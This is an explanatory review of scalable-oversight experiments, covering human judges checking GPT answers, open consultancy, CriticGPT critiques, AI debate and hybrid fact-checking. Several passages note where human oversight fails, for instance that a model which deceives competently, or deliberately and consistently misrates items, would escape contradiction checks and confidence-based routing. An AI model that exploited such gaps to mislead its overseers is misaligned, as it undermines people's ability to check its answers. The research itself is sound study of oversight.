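Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on formal logic. Participants gave their own answer first, questioned GPT-3.5 (the March 2023 version) for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They couldn't use the internet. The instructions included the cross-examination techniques from the 2022 study. Before the conversation, half the participants also read a "one-turn debate", in which the model gave one argument for each option.

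The researchers gave each participant four questions, chosen so that GPT-3.5 answered exactly three correctly when asked directly. The model alone therefore scored 75%. Participants without the debates scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. Those with the debates scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives enough detail to work out how often assisted participants corrected the model's mistakes and how often they rejected its correct answers. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly, so they corrected about 38% of the model's mistakes. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 correct answers, or 18%. Although they rejected wrong answers at twice the rate of correct ones,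 they introduced more errors than they corrected because there were three times as many correct answers.

Even the 72 corrections overstate how well people caught mistakes. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer, although it had chosen the wrong one when the researchers tested it. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, or worked out the answer by combining information from different replies. This took some skill, but Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

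The debates seemed to help on the questions that the model got wrong, where participants who had read them were significantly more accurate than those who had not. But this comparison was exploratory, and the overall difference between 69% and 73% wasn't statistically significant. The debates also made participants more reluctant to move towards the model's answer. Their final probabilities were less accurate overall, probably because the model was right three times in four, so confidently deferring to it gave more accurate probabilities on average.

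### A harder baseline

The comparison with the model alone matters because many oversight studies use an easier comparison. In consultancy, a model argues for a single answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. Researchers usually assign the answer at random, so the model argues for the wrong one half the time and a judge who always agrees scores 50%. This design makes it easy to study how judges handle wrong answers, but real assistants aren't wrong half the time.

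In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend. If it is right on 75% of questions, a judge who always agrees with it scores 75%, compared with 50% in ordinary consultancy. A new oversight method that gets judges to 65% would therefore score 15 points higher than always agreeing in ordinary consultancy, but 10 points lower than always agreeing in open consultancy.

Open consultancy is also closer to how people use models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer of a deployed model is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. More elaborate methods remain mostly experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

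A model's own mistakes are also harder to catch than mistakes it is told to make. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues had weaker language models judge answers defended by a stronger model, the consultant. The judges did worse when the consultant had chosen a wrong answer itself than when the researchers had assigned it one. When the consultant defended the right answer, the judges did about equally well either way. This makes sense, because randomly assigned wrong answers include absurd answers to easy questions, while a strong model mostly chooses a wrong answer when the question is hard or misleading, and such a question would probably mislead a weaker judge too.

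The term open consultancy comes from Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), which proposes a tougher version where developers train the model to be as convincing as possible. Recchia and colleagues used a model without such training. They knew of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method, including debate over several turns, had beaten even this weaker version with a frontier model as the consultant. Debate over several turns has beaten ordinary consultancy.

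### Twenty minutes of research

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried to give people a better chance. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK and paid them $17.50 per question. Each freelancer answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, covering contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The consultant was GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), which was right on 36 of the 48.

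For each question, participants went through the same steps:

1. They stated how likely they thought each option was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new probabilities.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using any AI tools.
4. They gave their final probabilities.

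About half of the participants also received research guidelines, a list of six questions to investigate, each with a priority rating. GPT-4 had written them after being told that the answer might be wrong. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, the high-priority questions were about the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

Participants with the guidelines got 73% of the questions right, and those without got 74%. The difference wasn't significant, and neither group beat GPT-4's 75%. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores suggests that the guidelines could have raised accuracy on these questions by about one percentage point at most. In a more detailed analysis of participants' probabilities, people with guidelines improved slightly less than those without. This disadvantage appeared only among the first 67 participants.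 The guidelines made no clear difference for the other 39, who had somewhat different instructions and a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people answer the questions using web searches alone. They averaged 73%, about the same as the participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answer but no guidelines. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers seems to have pulled people towards GPT-4's score, helping those who were weakest at research and holding back the strongest. The web-search group was too small to establish this and wasn't randomly assigned, but the pattern is what one would expect if people mostly deferred to GPT-4.

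If so, showing the answer first wasted information. Suppose a person is right on 73% of two-option questions, a model is right on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree on about 62% of questions, and when they agreed, they would be right 89% of the time. A developer could accept those answers and send the rest to an expert. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some questions are hard for everyone. But if the person has already seen the model's answer and moved towards it, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

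### Confirmation bias or a reasonable update?

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and, on average, rose again after they spent 20 minutes researching the question, even when the answer was wrong. But among participants without guidelines, the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. Participants had come to believe that GPT-4 was probably right, and they may have counted support for part of its answer as support for the whole. One objection is that believing GPT-4 was reasonable, since it was right three times in four. Someone who knows nothing about surgery should become more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and will therefore be too confident whenever the answer is wrong.

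This objection explains the rise after reading the answer, but not the further rise after research. By then, participants had already had the chance to take GPT-4's track record into account, and only new evidence should have changed their minds. In terms of log odds, the measure that Recchia and colleagues used, Bayes' rule gives

change in log odds = ln [P(evidence if GPT-4 is right) / P(evidence if GPT-4 is wrong)]

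The starting confidence doesn't appear in this formula. If someone judges the evidence correctly, research can still mislead them on a particular question, but it can't raise their average confidence in GPT-4's answers across the cases where GPT-4 is wrong.

Someone could easily violate this rule while behaving sensibly on each question. Suppose a participant is 75% confident in GPT-4's answer, and her research uncovers a contradiction in 40% of wrong answers and no right ones. If she finds no contradiction, her confidence should rise to 83%, because she might have found one if the answer were wrong. If she does find one, it should fall to zero. Averaged over the wrong answers, her confidence should therefore fall from 75% to 50%. If it rises instead, she is missing contradictions, explaining them away, or reading too much into a search that was unlikely to find any.

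Participants' explanations fit this last possibility. One, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no such information is good evidence that an answer is right if the search would usually find mistakes, but weak evidence if a lay person has spent 20 minutes reading about an unfamiliar medical condition.

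The guidelines could make such a search look more thorough than it was. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which of the six guidelines would probably help a non-expert find the right answer. On average, the experts picked only 39% of the guidelines, and 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. For the Lojban questions, they picked 4 out of 18. Suppose two of the six guidelines are useful and a participant has time to follow two chosen at random. She will miss both useful ones 40% of the time, and may take the absence of any contradiction as a sign that GPT-4 was right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes between checks that would pass a false claim even if a person carried them out perfectly and checks that a person carries out incorrectly. By the experts' estimate, most of the guidelines were of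 the first kind, so following them more carefully would not have helped.

Poor guidelines can't be the main cause, though, because participants without them moved towards wrong answers just as much. The guidelines' only effect was to make people trust correct answers slightly less.

Some participants may also have been slow to take GPT-4's track record into account. One found the legal research inconclusive and leaned towards GPT-4's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". That was equally true before the research, so his final confidence could be reasonable if he had ignored it at first, but otherwise he was counting it twice. The rise in confidence was also measured on only 12 wrong answers, three from each subject, so a few questions on which websites repeat GPT-4's mistake could have a large effect.

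The experiment therefore gives good evidence that research didn't protect people from GPT-4's mistakes, and weaker evidence that confirmation bias was the reason. To separate the explanations, researchers could have some participants do their research before seeing the model's answer. If those participants found the contradictions and the others missed them, seeing the answer first must have distorted the search. If both groups missed them, the research was too hard.

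### Lay judges and an old model

Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods and don't claim that scalable oversight fails in general. They note that stronger methods, such as debates of several turns, might do better. Their questions also had only two options, which probably made the participants' task easier than most real work. Anyone who finds a fatal flaw in one option knows that the other is right, while a person reviewing a long report has to find which of its many claims is wrong and what should replace it.

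The participants were mostly lay people, and Recchia and colleagues expect that confirmation bias might be weaker when checking is easier, as it is for expert judges. A surgeon could have dismissed some of GPT-4's wrong answers at once. But using experts would change what the experiment tests, because the lay participants stand in for people who supervise a model that knows more than they do. Surgeons will be in a similar position once models outperform them.

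The age of the model is a further limitation. GPT-4 from June 2023 is very old by the standards of late 2026, and using a newer model could change the results in either direction. A newer model would probably write better research guidelines. It would also make fewer mistakes, but those that remained would presumably be harder for a lay person to find. They would also be harder to study. If the model were right on 95% of the questions, a set of 48 would contain only two or three wrong answers, too few to show how people respond to them. Researchers would have to select much harder questions, use far more of them, or plant mistakes.

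## Model-written critiques and debates for human judges

In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people had to find an answer's flaws themselves. A model can help by writing a critique, which lists flaws in an answer, or two models can debate, each arguing for a different answer in front of a human judge. Critiques have helped people find more flaws in summaries and code, but there is much less evidence that they lead to better verdicts. Since 2023, several experiments have found that debates help human judges, usually compared with an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

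### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained an OpenAI language model to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. They asked labellers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Assisted labellers also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be, and could adopt or edit any of them.

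With this help, labellers listed about 50% more flaws. They might have adopted false criticisms, so the researchers included summaries in which a person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Assisted labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labellers. The people who had hidden the flaws judged 71% of the assisted labellers' other criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labellers. Because the assisted lists were longer, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the published percentages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

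A judge who lists flaws must still decide which answer is better. Saunders and colleagues had first tested this decision in a task closer to RLHF, in which labellers compared summaries and the combined verdict of five people served as the gold label. Critiques written by people made these comparisons significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model produced only a small improvement that could have been noise, and the team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling.

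### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained with RLHF to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT.

Training a critic this way requires people to decide which of several critiques is best, and contractors often disagreed about critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors plant subtle bugs in code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. To keep out easy bugs, contractors checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Knowing the bug's location made the critiques easier to rank, and contractors agreed with each other more often. The researchers used the rankings to train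 the reward model for RLHF.

Contractors tested the result by comparing four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any serious problem, whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs, and how good it was overall. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote the human critiques, typically spending about 50 minutes on each.

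On code with planted bugs, CriticGPT caught many more of them than the contractors did, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. That test suited CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on planted bugs. A second test used bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. This one suited people, because it included only bugs that a contractor had already caught. CriticGPT still did better than a person alone, but by less:

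| Critique written by | Preferred to a person's critique | Coverage of serious problems | Nitpicks and invented bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | 60.4% | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

A person with CriticGPT clearly beat a person alone, but the overall preferences don't show that the pair beat CriticGPT alone, because the difference of 2.4 points is within the margin of error. People contributed mainly by removing bad comments. The form already contained CriticGPT's comments when contractors opened it, and contractors kept or deleted these comments more often than they added their own. These pre-filled comments resemble the highlighted labels in the study by Schroeder and colleagues, so anchoring is a concern here too.

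### Missed bugs and invented bugs

A critique with more comments is more likely to mention the real bug, but it is also more likely to contain an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure that runs after training. The procedure makes CriticGPT quote a piece of the code and comment on it, and generates four versions. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes CriticGPT add another quotation and comment to each, and continues until there are 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

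reward + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ is a number that the developer sets. Suppose a short critique has a reward of 2.0 and two comments, and a long one has a reward of 1.4 and five comments. With λ at 0.1, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With λ at 0.3, the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. The four settings that the researchers tried produced about two, three, four and five comments on average, and the usual version of CriticGPT had four. Higher settings missed fewer problems and raised more false ones. A person working with CriticGPT achieved a better combination of the two than CriticGPT did at any setting.

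McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training. The best setting presumably depends on how common bugs are, but both of their main tests used only code with a known bug. On correct code, an invented bug can only do harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs contain a bug, and a critic raises the share of bugs that raters catch from 50% to 70%. This corrects 20 verdicts. If invented bugs also lead raters to reject an extra 3% of the 900 correct programs, that adds 27 wrong verdicts, and the raters would have been more accurate without the critic. If half of the programs contained bugs, the same critic would correct 100 verdicts and add 15 wrong ones.

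One experiment measured verdicts directly. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers had generated many solutions to find problems hard enough for this test, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique and couldn't find the bugs either.

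Results were more encouraging on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. The researchers selected answers in which CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem and showed them to contractors with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates the benefit of critiques, though, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged half of all the answers and the rest were fine, the critiques would have exposed problems in 12% of them. Some contractors may also have lowered a rating because a mistaken critique persuaded them.

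### How a true critique can mislead

Even a critique with no invented flaws can bias a rater's verdict by what it leaves out. Suppose two answers each have two equally serious flaws, and a rater working alone finds any given flaw 40% of the time. On average, she favours neither answer. Now suppose a critic shows her both flaws in answer A and none in answer B. She will prefer B unless she finds both of B's flaws herself, which happens 16% of the time, so B wins 84% of the time even though everything in the critique is true. If the critique also leads her to spend less time on B, that figure rises.

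Neither OpenAI study tested this directly, but some of their results suggest the risk is real. In the summary experiment, assisted labellers adopted about as many of the model's criticisms as unassisted labellers wrote in total. Since the assisted labellers' lists were about 50% longer, they must have written only about half as many criticisms of their own as the unassisted labellers did. Their lists therefore depended heavily on which flaws the model identified, though they didn't necessarily search less, because the model had already raised some of the points they would have made.

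Labellers also rated the model's summaries lower with assistance, giving them an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 without it, and the share of summaries in which they found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%. The lower ratings may be more accurate, but most of the additional flaws were minor. The model had to produce criticisms even for a perfect summary, and the assistance did not point out strengths.

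If every answer lost 0.7 points, comparisons between answers would not change. The bias distorts comparisons when a critic finds some kinds of flaw more easily than others. McAleese and colleagues noticed that training had led CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A developer who used its critiques to compare two coding models could therefore favour the model with the more unusual bugs.

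Critiques may also leave out flaws that are hard to put into words. Saunders and colleagues had a model pick the better of two summaries, and it did better using its own estimate of whether each summary was flawed than using human ratings of how severe the flaws it named were. The model apparently detected some bad summaries whose flaws it could not describe, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models.

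### One adviser or two opponents

Another way to counter a one-sided critique is to have a second model argue the other side. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and respond to each other before a judge picks the winner. The hope is that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one, so the opponent can point out false claims the judge would miss alone. In consultancy, the judge hears from only one model.

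Early results with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text gained nothing from the arguments. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

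*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reported a better result a year later. Judges who could not see a text were more accurate after a debate between two debaters who could read it than after a consultancy, in which a lone adviser argued for the right answer half the time. When the arguments came from people, who were more skilled than the language models also tested, judges were more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Supporters of debate would hope for this pattern, since it suggests that more persuasive models could make debates more informative and lone advisers more dangerous.

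In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judge and used language models as debaters. Non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

When a text is hidden from the judge, the debaters have facts that the judge lacks and can pass them on. A more capable model might also have a different advantage, which is being better at reasoning about material that the judge can see. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker language models in place of human judges. The judge couldn't see the text for reading questions, but it had the whole problem in mathematics, coding and logic, where its only disadvantage was being the weaker model.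 Debate beat randomly assigned consultancy on every task. But when nothing was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to the review of this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reached a similar conclusion in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). They used debate to label rewards for training, and their judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

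Debate lets the judge see both sides, and training models against an opponent also seems to make their arguments more informative, even without a rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) compared one-turn debates with "double consultancy", which shows the judge a separate argument for each answer. The two formats look identical to the judge because nobody can reply in a single turn. Judges were equally accurate in both at first, but as training went on, arguments from models rewarded for winning debates led them to the right answer more often than arguments from models trained as consultants. The debaters in the two human studies below had not been trained to win debates, so those studies may understate what debate can do.

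### Judges with beliefs of their own

Raters often have opinions on the claims they check, whereas few people have an opinion on a story they have not read. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as claims about how well homemade masks work. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants and had access to reference sources. Judges could ask questions in both the debate and consultancy formats, and each format had 448 sessions.

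| Judges | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The improvements given in the abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences between final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. They make debate look much more useful to people with mainstream views because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics wasn't significant.

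Debate's advantage over consultancy came mostly from judges who started out right and were less likely to be talked out of their answer. Among those who started with low confidence, 11.8% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 40.7% after a consultancy. Among those who started out very confident, the figures were 13.1% and 26.7%. Judges who started out wrong corrected themselves about equally often in the two formats.

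This pattern partly reflects the consultant's randomly assigned answers, since judges heard no reply to the wrong ones. From the published breakdown, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If a consultant is right with probability p, then

judge's accuracy = 0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

The formula gives 60% when p is 0.5, matching the table, 70% when p is 0.7, the same as debate, and 79% when p is 0.9. Debate gets no comparable benefit from a more knowledgeable model, because one of the two debaters always has to defend the wrong answer. The formula slightly overestimates accuracy under consultancy, since judges find a model's own mistakes harder to spot than wrong answers it was assigned to defend. Still, a consultant that gave its best answer would only need to be right somewhat more than 70% of the time to match or beat debate here. The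 one-turn debates in Recchia and colleagues' study produced no gain over the model's own accuracy, which is a stricter standard.

Debate also reduced overconfidence. Judges' Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. This is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence in an answer and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence was only slightly informative after debates and worse than uninformative after consultancies.

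### Debates between newer models

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a larger test with newer debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known facts in science and technology, such as whether a market for supersonic passenger flights ever existed. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were not experts, and no text was hidden from them. About half of them held a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

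Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group, a significant improvement, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. The 16-point gain probably exaggerates the effect of debate. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had only 92 people, and its low starting score may have been partly bad luck. If so, even random answers afterwards would have brought the score back towards 50%. The final score of 53 out of 92 isn't, by itself, significantly better than guessing.

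Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other judges. Across all three groups, which had about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This gain is smaller but is better evidence, because 59% accuracy among that many people is clearly above chance. The comparison with consultancy remains uncertain, because only 80 people were in the consultancy group and their true accuracy could plausibly have been between 38% and 60%.

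Combining judges' verdicts helped somewhat more. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual verdicts and weighted each by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Discussion among the judges added nothing to the gain from reading the debate. Confidence also helped identify reliable verdicts. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample.

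Language models judging the same debates gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger judges already knew most of the facts, while the small ones couldn't evaluate the arguments.

These figures also provide a baseline missing from the comparison with consultancy. Without reading any debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right about 85% of the time, compared with 59% for people who had read one. The human judges were at a disadvantage because the researchers had made sure that about half of them started with a mistaken belief. Even so, a developer would have gotten much more accurate verdicts on these questions by asking either model directly.

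## Fact-checking with different forms of AI assistance

An assistant can give raters the sources it found and leave the verdict to them, rather than argue for an answer. Two fact-checking experiments compared this kind of help with model-written explanations. In both, an explanation with a verdict raised accuracy most when the model was right and lowered it most when the model was wrong, while source material alone did no measurable harm. The larger experiment, by Jain and colleagues, also tested a rule for choosing which items a person needs to rate.

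### Explanations or passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers judge whether claims were true. The claims, half of them true, came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that people wrote using Wikipedia and intended to fool others. Each person judged 20 claims, and the researchers split the participants into five groups of 16 with different kinds of help. The help included explanations from GPT-3.5 (the June 2023 version), which had read the same ten Wikipedia passages that some participants saw.

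On average, the passages and the explanations seemed equally good. Accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with an explanation, and reading an explanation took only 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for the passages. But GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims, and the two kinds of help had very different effects there:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
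|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People over-relied on the explanations, and those who read a wrong one did worse than people with no help. People given both the explanation and the passages still scored lower on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong than people given only the passages, even though they spent 2.7 minutes per claim and so presumably read the passages. Each group made only about 70 judgements of wrong explanations, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

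Showing participants explanations for both sides, as in a one-turn debate, prevented most of the over-reliance on GPT-3.5 but also lost much of the benefit when it was right. The two-sided explanations worked partly because GPT-3.5 was weak. It sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, and in about 27% of the reasons participants gave, they said that both explanations had reached the same answer. People who rejected a single wrong explanation also often did so because it contradicted itself, which a better model would do less often. For example, GPT-3.5 called it false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx.

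Two features of the study limit what it shows about professional raters. Participants without help saw only the claim and were mostly guessing, whereas a real fact-checker can search the web. And no group clearly beat GPT-3.5 alone, which was right on 78% of the claims. Weighting the table by that percentage gives about 77% for the best group, which had both the passages and the explanation.

### Choosing what people should rate

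Jain and colleagues used a more realistic task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini (then called Bard) gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. For each sentence, three trained fact-checkers judged its accuracy, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

The model rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

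1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for support or contradictions.
3. It selected word-for-word quotations from the results.
4. It explained whether the quotations supported each claim.
5. It gave an overall verdict, which was "accurate" only if every claim was accurate.

The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs with formatting errors, which left 33 on average. They used the most common verdict as the model's rating and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the model's confidence. If 20 of 33 outputs called a sentence accurate, the rating was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Confidence was never below 0.5 because there were only two possible verdicts.

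The human raters were online workers from Prolific who could research each sentence on the web. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) describes the design as a form of sandwiching.

Jain and colleagues then tried hybridization, which means giving each item to either the model or the human raters. The model's rating stood if its confidence was above 0.62. Otherwise, the majority vote of the human raters replaced it. This sent 280 sentences, about one in seven, to people:

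| Rater | 1,638 sentences with high model confidence | 280 sentences with low model confidence | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 92.4% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Unassisted people (majority vote) | 82.2% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| Hybrid | 92.4% (model) | 71.3% (people) | 89.3% |

(The figures for the 1,638 sentences follow from those in the other two columns.) The total can be calculated directly:

hybrid accuracy = model's accuracy + share sent to people × (people's accuracy − model's accuracy on that share)

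Here that is 87.7 + 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 89.3%. People were less accurate than the model overall, but the combination beat both because the model's accuracy fell by 32 points from its high-confidence to its low-confidence sentences, while people's fell by only 11. In a later round, people who saw the model's evidence reached 84.5% on the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to about 91.3%.

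Even perfect raters could have raised the total only to 93.5%, because about 125 of the model's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences where its confidence was high, and this rule never sends those sentences to a person. Hybridization therefore saves a lot of human work, but it doesn't protect against confident mistakes or against a model that deliberately and consistently misrates something.

### Ten versions of the same task

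The model's output had separate parts, so Jain and colleagues could choose which ones to show raters. In a second wave of experiments, they compared ten groups. One worked without help. The other nine saw different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, or a "debate" made up of two outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and one with arguments that it was inaccurate. All nine assisted groups read several warnings that the information could be misleading.

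These comparisons use individual ratings, because there were too few ratings per sentence for useful majority votes. They cover the same 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
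| Evidence and reasoning (two groups, with and without confidence) | Higher | No clear change | – |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change | – |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | About 53% | – |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | About 46% | – |
| Debate | About 69% | About 59% | 64.9% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the published averages and regression coefficients, so they could be off by a few points.

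The caption of the paper's main figure gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the text gives 67.3%. The results split by whether the model was right support the lower figure. The model was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so unassisted accuracy should be 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5, or 67.4%. The 69.3% is therefore probably a typo. Using it would shrink the benefit of evidence from 6 points to 4.

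Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Reasoning with verdicts helped more when the model was right, but lowered raters' accuracy by about 16 points when the model was wrong. Its overall gain of 2.5 points wasn't significant. Debate didn't help, but it did no measurable harm. Jain and colleagues note that they hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, and that the debate gave raters twice as much text as any other version. Some raters may have ignored it.

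The result for evidence is less certain than it looks. With nine assisted groups, the chance that at least one would differ this much from the unassisted group by luck is up to about 19%. Evidence significantly beat only two of the other forms of help, debate and the verdict with confidence. The finding of "no measurable harm" is based on about 111 sentences that the model got wrong. Judging by the uncertainty in similar comparisons, the true effect on those sentences could plausibly be anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 10.

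It is also hard to separate the harmful versions from the harmless ones. Jain and colleagues conclude that raters over-relied on a verdict if it came with reasoning or confidence, but not if they saw the verdict alone or no verdict at all. But accuracy on the model's mistakes fell by an estimated 8.4 points in at least one of the groups without significant over-reliance, close to the barely significant drop of 8.7 points for the verdict with confidence. The versions with reasoning and verdicts were clearly harmful when wrong, but the data don't distinguish between the milder versions.

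Raters in all nine assisted groups spent longer on each sentence than unassisted raters, and those who saw only search results were the slowest.

### Why verdicts can spoil good evidence

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did much worse on the model's mistakes than the evidence-only group, even though they also had the quoted evidence that helped that group. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, adding an explanation to the passages also seemed to lower accuracy, from 54% to 43%, when the explanation was wrong. In both cases the extra text apparently changed how people used the sources.

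*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible reason. In the study, 208 crowdworkers each saw eight claims with a verdict and a certainty score from Qwen2.5-14B, and could open two source documents in the same window. Some also saw an explanation of either the verdict or the model's uncertainty. Participants called the documents the most useful information in every condition, but they used them less often when they had an explanation to read. Those who trusted the model more also tended to rely on the explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents.

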